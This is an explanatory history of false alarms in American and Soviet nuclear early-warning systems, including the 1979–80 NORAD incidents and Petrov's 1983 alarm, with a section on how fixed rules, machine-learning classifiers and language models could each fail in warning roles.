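# False Alarms in Nuclear Early Warning, and What AI Changes

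## How does a nuclear early-warning system work, and what is a false alarm?

A nuclear early-warning system is the set of sensors, computers and command posts that a state uses to detect a missile launch and judge whether it is an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War, Russia inherited the Soviet one, and China is now building its own. Such a system can give a false alarm, which is a warning of attack when there is none (a false positive), or it can miss a real attack (a false negative).

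American planners express their version of the problem as an "always/never" requirement. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that a president's launch order must always get through, and that no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. Neither half of the rule guards against a false alarm, because a president persuaded to fire by a false warning still gives a valid order, which the controls against unauthorized launch would not stop.

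The first early-warning systems were radars built to detect bombers. In 1957 the United States and Canada finished a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle, just as the Soviet Union developed the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which those radars could not detect. Missile-warning radars followed in 1961 and gave about 15 minutes of notice, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). Infrared satellites, which the United States began to launch in the 1970s, increased the warning time to between 25 and 30 minutes, nearly the whole flight of a missile from Soviet territory.

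### From launch to command post

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, divides the American system into sensors, the computers and communication links that process their data, and the command posts where officers decide what the data mean. The equipment has changed since, but the division still applies.

A missile's engines burn for several minutes after launch, and the exhaust plume glows in the infrared. Satellites detect that heat about a minute after launch, and the system compares it with heat signatures from earlier missile launches. Two satellites that detect the same plume from different angles can fix its position in three dimensions (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*). Hayes analyzes a 2011 instruction from US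 Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, and a newer version may have replaced it.

The plume vanishes when the engines burn out. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then detect the missile in mid-flight. A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, so it can detect a solid object at any temperature. Tracking the missile gives its trajectory, which is used to predict where and when it will hit.

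The instruction Hayes quotes divides the remaining work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out from location and direction whether the launch threatens anyone, and notification means passing the result to the command centers. Much of this is automatic. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), the system generates an alert by itself if the processed data cross a preset threshold, such as a large enough heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. People retain the authority to act on the alert.

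In 1980 those people sat at four command posts: NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, then the bomber and missile force; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the radars for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of the same data, so their duty officers could compare two computations. Data from the remaining sensors went only to NORAD, which sent the other posts its analysis.

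### The minutes available

A land-based missile from Russia needs around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might need half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. If the president wants to fire before the warheads land, everything from detection to the launch of American missiles has to happen within that time. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, set out the sequence for a land-based Russian missile in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

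| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the plume |
| 4 | Warning teams must report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; warning teams confirm an attack |
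| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity by code; the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20–27 | Crews verify the order; land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |

The president has at most seven minutes on this schedule, and radar confirmation arrives partway through. If the radars report at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to weigh a warning that both kinds of sensor support. Advisers may be absent, since Blair notes that senior officials sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events.

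Other estimates are similar. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and President Carter's national security adviser assumed three to seven. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, allows five minutes for the launch sequence and 25 for everything before it, but the 25 minutes also have to cover detection, assessment and communication.

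Submarine-launched missiles leave much less time to decide. In Blair's sequence, about ten minutes pass between the president's order and the last silo launch. If a missile's flight takes 15 minutes, the order would have to come around minute five, when the president may not yet have received a call. This is a rough bound, because radars detect submarine missiles sooner than land-based ones and inland silos are farther away than coastal targets. Even so, there isn't enough time for a full deliberation of the kind in the table.

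### The warning conferences

US officers assess warnings in conference calls, which have had three levels. In the lowest, the missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts compare their data until NORAD's commander judges whether North America is under threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes this conference as a routine response to foreign missile launches. If a threat looks possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and directs first steps to protect the forces, which can include sending up a flying command post. The top level, the missile attack conference, adds the president.

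Under 1977 White House procedures published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference moved immediately to the highest level, a missile attack conference, if NORAD rated its confidence medium or high. Officials rehearsed the attack conference that year and invited Carter to take part, according to the National Security Archive. As of October 1980, the Pentagon had never convened a real one. At least some of the names have since changed, and the 2011 instruction refers to a National Event Conference and a National Threat Conference.

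The number of false alarms depends on which level of alert is counted. Hart and Goldwater found that between January 1979 and June 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences, for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and another 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four warnings went as far as a threat assessment conference. Under the definition used here, the routine conferences are not false alarms, the 147 include both false alarms and real foreign launches that needed evaluation, and the four are the cases in which the system came nearest to reporting an attack.

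### Why two kinds of sensor

The main technical safeguard is dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors relying on different physical effects, normally infrared and radar, must both confirm an attack. A lighting effect that resembles a missile launch in infrared should not appear on radar, and a stray object that produces a radar echo has no rocket plume for the infrared sensor to detect.

Accounts differ on the stage at which dual phenomenology applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timeline, the president hears of a threat from satellite data before the radars have detected anything, and Hart and Goldwater likewise describe the satellites as the trigger for the whole process. Most likely, one sensor is enough to get people on the phone, while warning teams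 wait for the second before they confirm an attack. If so, a false alarm can still reach a leader, but dual phenomenology limits how long the leader should go on believing it, provided there is time to wait for the radars.

Warning troops abroad of shorter-range missiles follows a looser standard. Hayes points out that commanders there have adopted "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports, because a soldier who takes shelter unnecessarily loses little. The same satellites provide both kinds of warning.

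### Launch on warning and strategic stability

The danger of a false alarm depends on how a state plans to respond to warning of an attack. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. American officials generally call this "launch under attack". A state can instead wait for detonations and retaliate with whatever survives, in which case a false alarm becomes clear when half an hour passes and nothing explodes. Under launch on warning, someone has to recognize the error before the decision window closes, because no one can recall a ballistic missile.

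Countries may want to launch early because an attack could destroy their weapons before they can launch them. In the 1970s American planners feared that a surprise attack by thousands of Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos and the means to command them. In 1979, according to War on the Rocks, the United States adopted a posture that would let it fire the missiles before they were hit. The president does not have to use this option, and US forces can withstand an initial attack, as defenders of the current posture stress in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) concluded that the ability to fire promptly was worth keeping, but granted that deciding under such time pressure raises the risk of miscalculation.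 Critics would give up the option, and the dispute is unresolved. China is moving toward the same option. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes a developing Chinese ability to strike back before an enemy's first warheads detonate.

The dispute rests on the idea of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis. If both sides know that enough of the other's weapons would survive an attack to make retaliation certain, neither gains by striking first. If their weapons are exposed, each side has a reason to use its own before losing them, and to suspect that the other is thinking the same. Early warning can strengthen or weaken this stability. It can let a state launch exposed missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, which makes a surprise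 attack less tempting, but this protection is only as reliable as the warning. A state that launches on a false warning starts an inadvertent nuclear war, one begun in the mistaken belief that it is already under attack.

### Where false alarms come from

False alarms enter the chain at different points, and the point of entry largely determines which check can catch them.

Sometimes a sensor detects something real but harmless. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and in October 1979 a radar on Mount Hebo in Oregon generated a false launch report from an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Satellites can also detect heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground that resemble a missile's plume. Dual phenomenology works best against this kind of false alarm.

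The hardware or software that handles sensor data can also fail. NORAD told the senators that a computer or communications device transmitted false information perhaps two or three times a year. A faulty chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. In such cases the sensors themselves show no attack, so an officer with a direct sensor feed can compare it with the warning display and see that the two disagree.

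Test data can leak into the live system, as a simulated Soviet attack did in November 1979. Experienced officers may recognize the nonsense that a bad chip tends to produce, but a simulation is harder to spot because it is designed to look like a real attack. Officers can again catch the error by checking the sensor feed.

A false alarm can also come from a real launch that officers or computers misread. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a White House record published by the National Security Archive. A second sensor cannot catch this kind of error, because satellite and radar both correctly detect a missile in flight, and the mistake is about where it is going or why. Further tracking shows where the missile is going, but working out why it was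 launched may require knowledge of the other state's plans.

Finally, an intelligence report can be false. The 2011 instruction defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent, arriving minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand and probably from intelligence sources. Such a report may rest on a forged document or a misunderstood exercise, and radar cannot check a claim about intentions. Chambers and colleagues describe this intelligence as far more ambiguous than sensor warning of a launch. None of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 began with such a report, but this is weak evidence of how often false intelligence occurs, because those conferences existed to judge missile detections. Even when no missile is detected, false intelligence can do harm by leading officers to expect an attack when the next ambiguous signal comes in.

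### Three kinds of machine

Automation is as old as missile warning, and talk of "AI" in nuclear systems often runs together machines that fail differently.

Fixed-rule automation follows rules written by programmers, such as raising an alert when heat exceeds a set level. The same input always gives the same output, and engineers can trace an alert back to the rule that triggered it. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, put missile early warning in this category. Rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, then passes the result to human operators for validation.

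A machine-learning classifier learns from examples to tell a missile plume from a sunlit cloud, without anyone writing down the rule. Training adjusts the program until it sorts the examples well. Deep learning does this with many-layered networks and works well on images and signals. However, such a program does not understand the wider context of its task and often needs retraining when conditions change.

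Language models are trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text, and people use them to summarize, translate and answer questions. They can also confabulate, which means presenting an invented false statement as fact. According to the European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), moving from rule-based models to deep-learning models, which include language models, would bring a different and larger set of problems.

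The American alarms of 1979 and 1980, the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 all date from the era of fixed rules, as does the argument over how close they came to causing a war. Detecting a very rare event without raising false alarms is difficult for both fixed rules and machine-learning classifiers. The risk that AI might mistake a harmless signal for a missile, or filter out the one reading that would have exposed an error, comes mainly from classifiers. Language models matter most where a false intelligence report could reach a commander as a fluent summary. Whether a person would notice the mistake is a question for all three kinds of system, and distrust between states makes a false alarm more dangerous whichever kind produced it.

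## What caused the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

Officers quickly recognized the Greenland radar's moon echoes of October 1960 as a false alarm, and by the government's count such alarms stayed rare for years. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, national security adviser Brzezinski (1978) told President Carter that the warning system had given seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976. NORAD's commander had no confidence in any of the seven warnings. The count may be too low, because false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 stayed virtually unknown for many years, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

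Three months after that memo, on 21 June 1978, the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference that lasted seven minutes. In *Daily Report Item* (1978), Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, traced it to a computer mistake in PARCS, a radar that detects missiles only near the end of their flight. Odom thought an attack very unlikely from the start, because PARCS would be among the last sensors to detect one.

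The alarms of the next two years came closer together, and several began in a new computer system called 427M. Hart and Goldwater say it was conceived in 1968 and came on line in 1979. It had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put its initial operational capability at November 1981, five years late. NORAD was therefore testing and debugging 427M while relying on it for live warning.

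### October 1979: a rocket body falls out of orbit

The alarm of 3 October 1979 began when the Mount Hebo radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, and the new computers were not involved. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had called at 4 a.m. One of three West Coast radars had indicated, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast.

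Odom noted that the rules required the duty officer to start a higher-level call that included Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers considered it but went no further than a threat assessment conference. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" before the missile was due to strike. The infrared satellites could have contradicted the radar, but that left little time to check them.

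### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. The data came from a simulation that NORAD used to test its 427M computer system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that account a distortion, because the test software's output moved into the live warning display and nobody could explain how. NORAD investigated for four months. In a March 1980 letter published by the Archive, its commander, General James Hartinger, reported that NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure in tests, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

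NORAD officers could not immediately dismiss the apparent attack. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president or the defense secretary aboard.

Sensor data showed that the alarm was false. According to an explanation that Brown wrote for Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon checked their direct sensor feeds within 60 seconds and found the satellites and radars working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. In less than six minutes, the conference judged that the attack was not real.

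Later accounts give different numbers for both the missiles and the minutes. Brown's 200 counts only submarine-launched missiles, which Brown mentioned because the radars should have detected them. The National Security Archive, in a 2020 publication, gives 1,400 ballistic missiles, which is probably the total on the screens. The times measure different things. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran on the live system for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way. Brown's six minutes end with the judgement of the Pentagon conference. The Archive's 2020 headline says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which contradicts both Brown and the Foundation and is probably a mistake.

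Sources disagree about what US nuclear forces did in November 1979. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no US nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that missile crews went to the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, also says bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks and had the military's reports, but he was also trying to reassure a president. Bomber crews did start their engines in June 1980, so popular accounts may have misdated that detail to November 1979. NORAD's full investigation report might settle the question, but the Archive was still trying to get it declassified in 2012.

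### March 1980: more test data, then real missiles

Brown had assured Carter that it could not happen again, because NORAD now prohibited connecting the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. But test data entered the warning system as real twice the following March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, a computer at a new radar site, not yet in service, treated one simulated target as real. On 6 March, during a test of satellite data, a switch at a ground station in Australia was in the wrong position, so test data went out as real. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator in Australia, while William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, blamed a wrong order from the satellite station at Buckley in Colorado.

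Neither event frightened anyone. For the 6 March test, NORAD notified every participant 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights in its command center and opened a telephone line to all the users. Test data still leaked, but because of these precautions everybody knew a test was in progress.

The threat assessment conference a week later concerned real missiles. Submarines near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, had launched the four Soviet training missiles. Launches there were not unusual, but the projected impact area of one missile, known as a threat fan, reached North America. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, put the start of the conference at 9:32 p.m. on 14 March in Washington. Other records give the date as 15 March because they use Greenwich time. The conference ended five minutes later, after the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet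 far east. By then the president's airborne command post had begun to roll.

In one passage, GAO attributes this alarm to the Mount Hebo radar, but its own table of incidents lists that radar as the cause of an October alarm, so the March date is probably a mistake.

### May and June 1980: the number 2

The alarms of May and June 1980 came from a communications multiplexer, a small computer that did no warning analysis. NORAD's main computers analyzed the sensor data, and the multiplexer put the results into message form and sent them to SAC, to the Pentagon and its alternate command post, and to Canadian headquarters in Ottawa.

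The multiplexer constantly sent filler messages so that NORAD would know these lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with 2s, in random positions and in messages to random command posts. A count of 000 missiles could become 002 or 200, and the screens at the command posts displayed whatever arrived.

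NORAD was sending false warnings that the other three commands could see, but the warnings did not appear on its own screens because its data arrived by another route.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command post briefly showed a different number. The duty officers recognized an anomaly and took no action, and NORAD began a technical investigation. Brown described the incident to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

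At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the fault returned and lasted longer. The sequence below uses Brown's timings and adds details from Hart and Goldwater.

| Minutes after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then quickly 200; NORAD tells SAC by phone that it has no sign of any |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
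| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, apparently from the northern radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles; the duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| Shortly after | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already; the duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
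| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force personnel told the senators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers on the screens did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks at the same time.

The first clue had also exposed the simulation in November. The other two depended on luck, because this fault happened to be random. If the chip had put the same believable number into every message, the displays at SAC and the Pentagon would have matched, and only the direct sensor feeds would have contradicted them.

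SAC's crews still started their engines, because the duty officer was instructed to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that SAC takes this precaution even when it knows the data to be ambiguous, since bombers caught on the ground cannot escape. He added that a few Soviet test launches also last long enough, or look odd enough, for SAC to alert its crews. On 3 June the crews soon shut their engines down but stayed in the aircraft until the alert ended. According to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, the president's airborne command post at Andrews Air Force Base also taxied into position for takeoff, and held there once the threat had vanished from the Pentagon's screens.

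One aircraft did take off. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening it also triggered standard precautions, including preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for launch. Although NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no attack, the procedure was already under way, so the plane took off and stayed up for several hours. No one had misjudged the warning at that point. The Pacific Command responded as it would have if the conference had been called to assess a real threat.

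Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each June alarm had lasted about three minutes. That must be how long it took to discount the data, since the bomber alert of 3 June lasted half an hour.

Engineers then added software meant to catch the error if it recurred, and NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. It recurred on 6 June at 3:38 p.m. The new software did not catch the error, the false data went out to the other command posts, and SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Crews ran to their aircraft and started engines for the second time in four days. NORAD reported at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that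 officers did not escalate this alarm to a threat assessment conference and that the president's plane did not move. GAO's list of threat assessment conferences includes 6 June, apparently by mistake.

*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a talking paper by a NORAD staff officer, found the same computer configuration in all three events and blamed a bad chip on a transmitter board. Outside laboratories ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins, and the contractor that analyzed the failures concluded that the chip was the cause. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Intermittent faults are hard to reproduce, and the chip remains the best explanation, but it explains only part of what happened. The Pentagon also cited "faulty message design." A stray 2 could look like an attack only because the filler messages were blank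 attack warnings.

### Which night was the 3 a.m. call?

The most famous story from these years comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, a White House staff member at the time and later defense secretary. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

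Gates blamed exercise tapes, which would put the call to Brzezinski on 9 November 1979, and the National Security Archive gave that date in 2012. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and the 2,200 reported to Brzezinski is closer to the 2,020 on SAC's screen in June than to the 1,400 of November. Odom, who is supposed to have woken Brzezinski, was also on the phone in the early hours of 3 June. His note about the June conference, which the National Security Archive published in 2020, reads, "I monitored the call last night – eerie."

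This does not prove that Odom then called Brzezinski. June also fits the story poorly in one respect, because the officers on duty doubted the data within minutes, while in Gates's version Brzezinski came within a minute of telling the president about an all-out attack. Most likely, Gates or Brzezinski later combined the June phone calls with the November tapes. The story is weak evidence about either night, and the calls should not be counted as an extra incident.

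### What the military repaired

Officers at NORAD told Hart that the command had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979 and been refused for lack of funds. After the simulated attack, NORAD got the money and set up a $16 million test facility in Colorado Springs, outside the mountain. The facility duplicated the functions of 427M, so programmers could test new software without touching the live system. It began work in September 1980.

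The fixes for June went into the messages themselves. Hart and Goldwater list the main ones:

- NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. The new filler message reported only the state of the connection and had no space for a number of missiles.
- New software traced each message through its preparation, to check that what went out matched what had gone in. Engineers also added a check value, calculated from the digits of the message, so that a receiving computer could tell if any digit had changed on the way.
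- A new display at NORAD showed what it was sending to the other command posts, and an alarm sounded if a message with missile numbers went out.
- SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors under most conditions.

GAO adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning message. In the meantime, the command posts kept special voice lines open to one another, and NORAD sent its warnings through a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. The backup lacked some of the displays NORAD used for detailed attack assessment.

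The order to compare data has the widest reach of these changes because it would work against faults that no one has thought of yet. But every check before the order to start engines takes time, and bombers have very few minutes to get clear of a submarine-launched attack. The senators defended the early engine start as prudent for that reason.

There was less agreement about the deeper cause. Odom did not trust the military to investigate itself, and in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, partly to blunt public criticism. Brown relied on a task force of computer experts, and the Senate also investigated. Hart and Goldwater found no link between the alarms and the way the Air Force ran its warning system, but they were troubled that four commands shared the management and that NORAD had to buy its computers under the same rules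 as payroll machines. They wanted NORAD exempted from those rules. GAO found no evidence that the purchasing rules had caused the false alarms or the delays in the system. It blamed the alarms on faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. It attributed the delays to scattered management and to an order from the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force to use standard military computers, which were inadequate for the task.

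GAO considered the failures of November and June preventable. But it expected sensors to produce false launch reports again, even though a newer radar in California had replaced Mount Hebo, because no system can cover every exception. Brown likewise warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day set off another alarm.

Brown also wrote that repeated false alarms must not lead officers to ignore a real warning. The senators had a related worry about 3 June. Once the officers had decided that the data were false, there seemed to be an "air of confusion" while they looked for the source. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began during the search, and whether any checklist or training had prepared them for it.

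## What happened in the Soviet Union in 1983 and in Russia in 1995?

The Soviet Union had its own accidents with test data. On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. The unit's commander demonstrated the combat computer by running it in training mode, without telling anyone higher up, and the training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command center, including that of the General Staff, which directed the Soviet armed forces. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the missiles would have hit. Pavel Podvig (2025) adds in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that in March 1979 operators used the trajectory of an American missile for calibration, and the system treated it as real.

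Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, found almost no documents on Soviet and Russian false alarms. Historians have to rely on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews, which limits what anyone can say about the two best-known cases, the satellite alarm of September 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of January 1995.

### September 1983: sunlight over the missile fields

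Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported missile launches from the United States. The usual explanation is that a satellite detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds and the computer misidentified it as missile exhaust plumes.

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko ("eye"), which Podvig (2002) describes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day in an elongated orbit, at altitudes from about 600 to nearly 40,000 kilometers. Near the top of its orbit, it viewed the American missile fields across the Arctic at a very low angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space just beyond the Earth's edge. It needed this angle because its sensors could not detect a missile's plume against the Earth. A satellite could therefore detect launches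 only while it was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the missile. This limited each satellite to about six hours of useful observation a day, so continuous coverage required at least four.

Soviet engineers chose this arrangement partly because they lacked sensors that could look straight down. They also had no ground stations abroad, and a satellite fixed over the United States would have been out of contact with stations on Soviet soil. The low angle also helped because sunlight reflected from the ground passed through a long stretch of air on its way to the satellite, and the air absorbed much of the infrared.

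Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the positions of the satellite, the sun and the missile fields that night. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit over a dark northern Europe. A line drawn from it to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field of land-based missiles, and continued into space would have hit the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one point. Near an equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite can line up so that clouds act like mirrors and reflect many times more light than usual toward the satellite. High clouds also lie above much of the air that would otherwise dim the glare. The computer counted more launches as different clouds caught the light.

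Forden and colleagues call their cloud explanation a guess, but it fits the official inquiry's finding that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defense units, described that finding in a 1993 memoir. Forden and colleagues also point out that in 1984 the Soviet Union began to keep a warning satellite in geostationary orbit above the eastern Atlantic, where it had a view of the same missile fields from a different direction. This is weaker support than it looks, because the Soviet Union had registered that orbital position in 1981 and meant to start using it in 1982, according to Podvig's 2002 history. The false alarm may have sped up a deployment that was already planned.

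The designers planned for up to nine satellites with overlapping views, partly so that sunlight or cloud reflections could not blind all of them at once. Seven were working in September 1983. Forden and colleagues count nine, but the system did not reach that number until 1987. Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days, and the military had not formally accepted the system for service until December 1982.

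### One launch, then four more

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' command center southwest of Moscow. The computer reported one launch, then four more over the next few minutes, and the alarm rose to the category of "missile attack." Petrov later said that the system gave its warning the highest reliability rating. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction.

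Operators also checked the picture from the satellite's smaller telescopes, an auxiliary channel, and saw no sign of a launch. Petrov then told the early-warning army's command center that he judged the alarm to be false.

Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him, even in that tense autumn. He expected an American first strike to be massive, and Kimball quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." The system was new, and operators knew it gave false alarms. Physics Today adds that the ground radars, which Petrov trusted more, showed nothing unusual.

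The timing of the radar evidence is the hardest to establish, but the lack of a radar track probably confirmed Petrov's judgement later and did little to form it. Soviet radars could detect a missile only when it rose over the horizon, about halfway through its flight and perhaps 15 minutes before impact. If Petrov decided within the first few minutes, the radars could not yet have detected anything, even in a real attack. The radars also belonged to other divisions of the early-warning army, and their data was combined with the satellite data one level above Petrov.

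### What is documented and what Petrov remembered

In Podvig's reconstruction, the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed. Forden and colleagues had already suspected this in 2000, because Petrov remembered his superiors calling him for more information, which they would hardly have done if they had not received the alarm. They nevertheless concluded that he "took no action." Popular accounts often say that Petrov withheld the warning. Kimball, for example, writes in a short account that he "refused to pass the alert to Moscow."

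If Podvig is right, Petrov could not have withheld the alarm, and his contribution was to promptly give his professional opinion that it was false. That still took some courage, because the designers were proud that a computer assessed the signals instead of people, and Petrov contradicted it over the telephone without knowing what his superiors would do.

The main points of the story rest on quite different evidence:

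| Point | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A serious satellite alarm in 1983, and a high-level inquiry | Votintsev's memoir; a semi-official Russian history |
| Software that mishandled sunlight | Votintsev's memoir |
| High clouds over Montana acting as mirrors | Calculation by Forden and colleagues |
| Automatic transmission up the chain | Podvig's reading of how the system worked; Petrov's memory of calls from above |
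| Petrov's reasons for doubt | Petrov's interviews |
| What the General Staff thought of the alarm | No known record |

The date of the 1983 episode is not entirely certain. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig's website, the semi-official history puts it in July, which may be a mistake. The mirror explanation requires a date near an equinox, which favors September, but Forden and colleagues built that explanation around the September date, so it can't settle the matter. The semi-official history also records a "stern conversation" afterwards between the defense minister and the system's chief designer.

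That conversation fits Petrov's belief that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. Votintsev reported a finding that the software was at fault, so if anyone did try to blame Petrov, the attempt failed. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account of the night, but he disputes the conclusion others drew from it, that one man's decision prevented a nuclear war.

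### What would Petrov's superiors have done?

Petrov's center reported to the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defense Forces, which reported to the General Staff. Podvig thinks officers at one of these levels would have recognized the alarm as false even if Petrov had said nothing. This is an inference, but the false alarm of 1978 supports it. That alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army recognized it as false within minutes. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile force. Only one obeyed, and the others recognized the order as a mistake.

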